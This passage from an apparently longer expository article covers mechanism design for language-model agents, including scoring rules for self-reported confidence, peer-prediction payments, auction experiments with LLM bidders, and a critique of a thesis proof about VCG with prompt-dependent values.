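People often don't respond to such incentives as the theory predicts. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson found that giving participants information about the incentives made their reports less truthful, with errors towards the middle of the scale. When participants chose directly among the lotteries that the score offers, most did not choose the one the theory predicts. A language model that reads about the scheme in a prompt might make similar mistakes. Training does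 not depend on the model understanding the scheme, because it strengthens whichever reports win more often.

### Honesty for every increasing utility

Zhang and colleagues define a standard that covers all these forms of utility. A mechanism is truthful by stochastic dominance if, for every threshold score, honesty is at least as likely to reach it as any other strategy. Honesty then maximises expected utility for every agent that prefers higher scores, even one that cares only about passing a cutoff. The RLCR reward fails this standard because a model that is 70% confident in its answer never scores 0.95 or more by reporting 70%, but does so 70% of the time by reporting 80%.

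Their main subject is peer prediction, where there is no answer key. In the earlier example, models A and B each label 80% of answers "right", and they agree on "right" in 68% of cases and on "wrong" in 8%. The Peer Truth Serum, an existing mechanism, pays for agreement and divides the payment by how common that label is. A match on "right" pays 1/0.8 = 1.25, and a match on "wrong" pays 1/0.2 = 5.

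| A's strategy, with B honest | Average payment | Chance of the top payment | Chance of winning one prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1.25 | 8% | 25% |
| Always "wrong" | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |
| Always "right" | 1.00 | 0% | 20% |

Honesty earns the highest average payment, but an agent that cares only about the top payment does better by always saying "wrong". If the developers divide each payment by 5 and use the result as the probability of winning a single prize, honesty is best both for that agent and for one that cares about the average.

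A single draw for a whole set of questions wastes most of the information in the answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the questions into K batches, hold a draw for each, and pay the average. This makes the score √K times as sensitive to better information as a score from one draw on a single batch.

For yes-or-no judgments, they also propose enforced agreement, a mechanism that needs no draws. It fixes in advance how many times A will be recorded as answering "right", for example on 80 questions out of 100. If A answers "right" on 90, the mechanism changes ten of those answers to "wrong" at random, then pays A for each match with B. A therefore gains nothing by overusing the common answer. Enforced agreement meets the stochastic-dominance standard if each judgment by A makes the same judgment by B more likely. With three or more possible answers, the guarantee can fail.

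These peer-prediction guarantees all replace the assumption of linear utility with the assumption that B is honest, so they make honesty an equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy.

### Language models as bidders

Auction experiments test whether models can find the best bid when they know the rules. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four older models bid in second-price auctions with three bidders and values between $0 and $49. They compared sealed bids with an ascending clock, where the price rises in steps and each bidder chooses whether to stay or leave. The table shows the average difference between bid and value.

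| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

The clock makes the mechanism obviously strategy-proof, a stronger property that Li defined in 2017. Whenever a bidder could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing honestly is at least as good as the best result of departing. The bidder can see that staying is safe while the price is below its value, without considering every possible set of rival bids.

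In many of their written plans, the models applied first-price logic to the sealed auction, aiming to bid just below value and keep a profit. GPT-4o planned to bid below value about as often in first-, second- and third-price auctions (66%, 68% and 60% of plans). When the researchers added a reminder that a bid decides whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, the average size of the error across the four models fell from $3.20 to $1.95.

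In another condition, telling the models to act as risk-averse bidders raised their average error from $3.20 to $4.71. A bidder who knows its value should bid that value in a second-price auction however much it dislikes risk, so curved utility does not explain the increase. The instruction made the models worse at finding the best bid.

More recent models make far smaller errors. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured the average error as a percentage of the average honest bid. In a sealed second-price auction, it was 54.9% for Llama-3-8B, 8.7% for GPT-4o and 0.2% for GPT-5-mini. The paper's estimate for people, reconstructed from published experiments, is about 5.7%. People tend to bid above their values, whereas most of the models that made errors bid below them. Zhu and colleagues also had a language model check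 whether the bidders' plans explained why honest bidding is safe. It found such an explanation in 2.7% of the older models' plans, 54% of GPT-5's and 58% of Claude Sonnet 5's.

A strategy-proof mechanism doesn't ensure truthful bidding, even when the outcome is efficient. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two models each played 30 runs of the same strategy-proof mechanism, and every run reached the efficient outcome. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equaled its true value of 90 in every run, but Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was exactly truthful in only one.

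None of this shows that models value money. Shah and colleagues supplied the quasilinear utility in the prompt by assigning each bidder a value and telling it to maximise expected profit. GPT-5-mini's result shows only that a model can act on such a utility almost perfectly. To test whether a model has one of its own, researchers would have to offer it a payment that someone will really make, such as a donation to a charity it chooses, in exchange for something it would otherwise avoid. They could then check whether its rate of exchange stays constant as the amounts grow.

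### Values that change with the prompt

A person's values usually stay fairly stable during an auction, but a language model may rank the same outcomes differently under different instructions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, presents a theorem that VCG fails for such agents. According to the theorem, for any payment scheme there are prompts under which honest reporting is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

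In the proof, an agent prefers outcome a under its actual prompt but would prefer outcome b under another. The agent misreports by stating the values it would have under the other prompt. Suppose a bank's model helps choose between a strict and a lenient reading of a regulation. Under its actual prompt, it values the strict reading at 5 and the lenient one at 3. Under the other prompt, it would value them at 1 and 6. The other agents together value the strict reading at 4 and the lenient one at 1.

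| The model's report | Selected reading | Its actual value | Usual VCG charge | Utility | Charge in Guo's proof | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (5 and 3) | Strict | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| False (1 and 6) | Lenient | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

The lie is profitable only because the charge in the proof has the wrong sign. VCG normally charges the agent for the harm its lie does to the others, which is 4 − 1 = 3. Guo's formula subtracts these terms in the opposite order, so the agent receives 3 instead. With the usual charge, the lie lowers the agent's utility from 5 to 0, and VCG's usual guarantee means that no other lie is profitable either.

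The proof also doesn't need the second prompt, because an agent whose values never changed could submit the same false report and gain just as much under the reversed charge. So the proof doesn't show that VCG fails when an agent's values depend on its prompt but stay fixed while the mechanism runs.

A problem arises if the prompt changes between the report and the outcome. Suppose the model honestly reports 5 and 3, the mechanism selects the strict reading, and someone then switches the model to the other prompt. The strict reading is now worth only 1 to it. If it had reported its later values, it would have received the lenient reading, worth 6, for a charge of 3. No charge can correct this, because the mechanism cannot determine which values should count. The designer has to decide that first, either by keeping the prompt the same throughout or by treating the person or company behind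 the model as the agent.

Guo's measurements suggest that such reversals are uncommon. In tests on 500 games, changing the prompt reversed a model's preference an estimated 1.5% to 3.1% of the time for four models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Reasoning errors within two steps were much more common, at 11% to 19%. Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, which the clock results support for a different reason. These mechanisms make the best action easier to find, but they don't determine which prompt's values should count.

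Self-assessment is less exposed to this problem because the reward formula fixes the reward for each bet. But a prompt can still change the model's belief. A model might be 70% sure of an answer when the question is neutral and 85% sure after the user insists the answer is right. Under a proper score, the model does best by reporting whichever belief it holds at the time. Developers should therefore ask for confidence during training with the same wording and context they will use later.

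### Mechanisms that need less than quasilinear utility

Truthfulness doesn't always require quasilinear utility, since an agent choosing from a fixed menu has no reason to misreport, whatever its preferences. In *Mechanism Design without Quasilinearity* (2020), Kazumura, Mishra and Serizawa characterise dominant-strategy mechanisms for a broad range of preferences over outcomes and payments. A monotonicity condition still determines which mechanisms are truthful. The mechanism has to use information about how an agent's willingness to pay changes with the price, so a single value for each outcome may not be enough.

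Some mechanisms don't require participants to report a numerical value for every outcome. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, by Duetting, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), considers advertisers who jointly produce a text, each with its own language model. The advertisers submit bids, and the mechanism combines their models' probabilities for each next token. The paper assumes only that each advertiser prefers a combined distribution closer to its own model's.

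Suppose one advertiser's model gives the word "beach" a probability of 80%, the other's gives it 20%, and the mechanism averages the two in proportion to the bids. With bids of 3 and 1, the average is 65%. If the first advertiser raises its bid to 4, the average rises to 68%, closer to its own model's 80%. Because a higher bid always moves the result in the bidder's favour, the designer can define a payment rule like that of a second-price auction.

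This approach suits companies that pay real money for influence over a text. It takes each language model's probabilities as given and collects only a bid, so it gives the models themselves no incentive to report their beliefs honestly.
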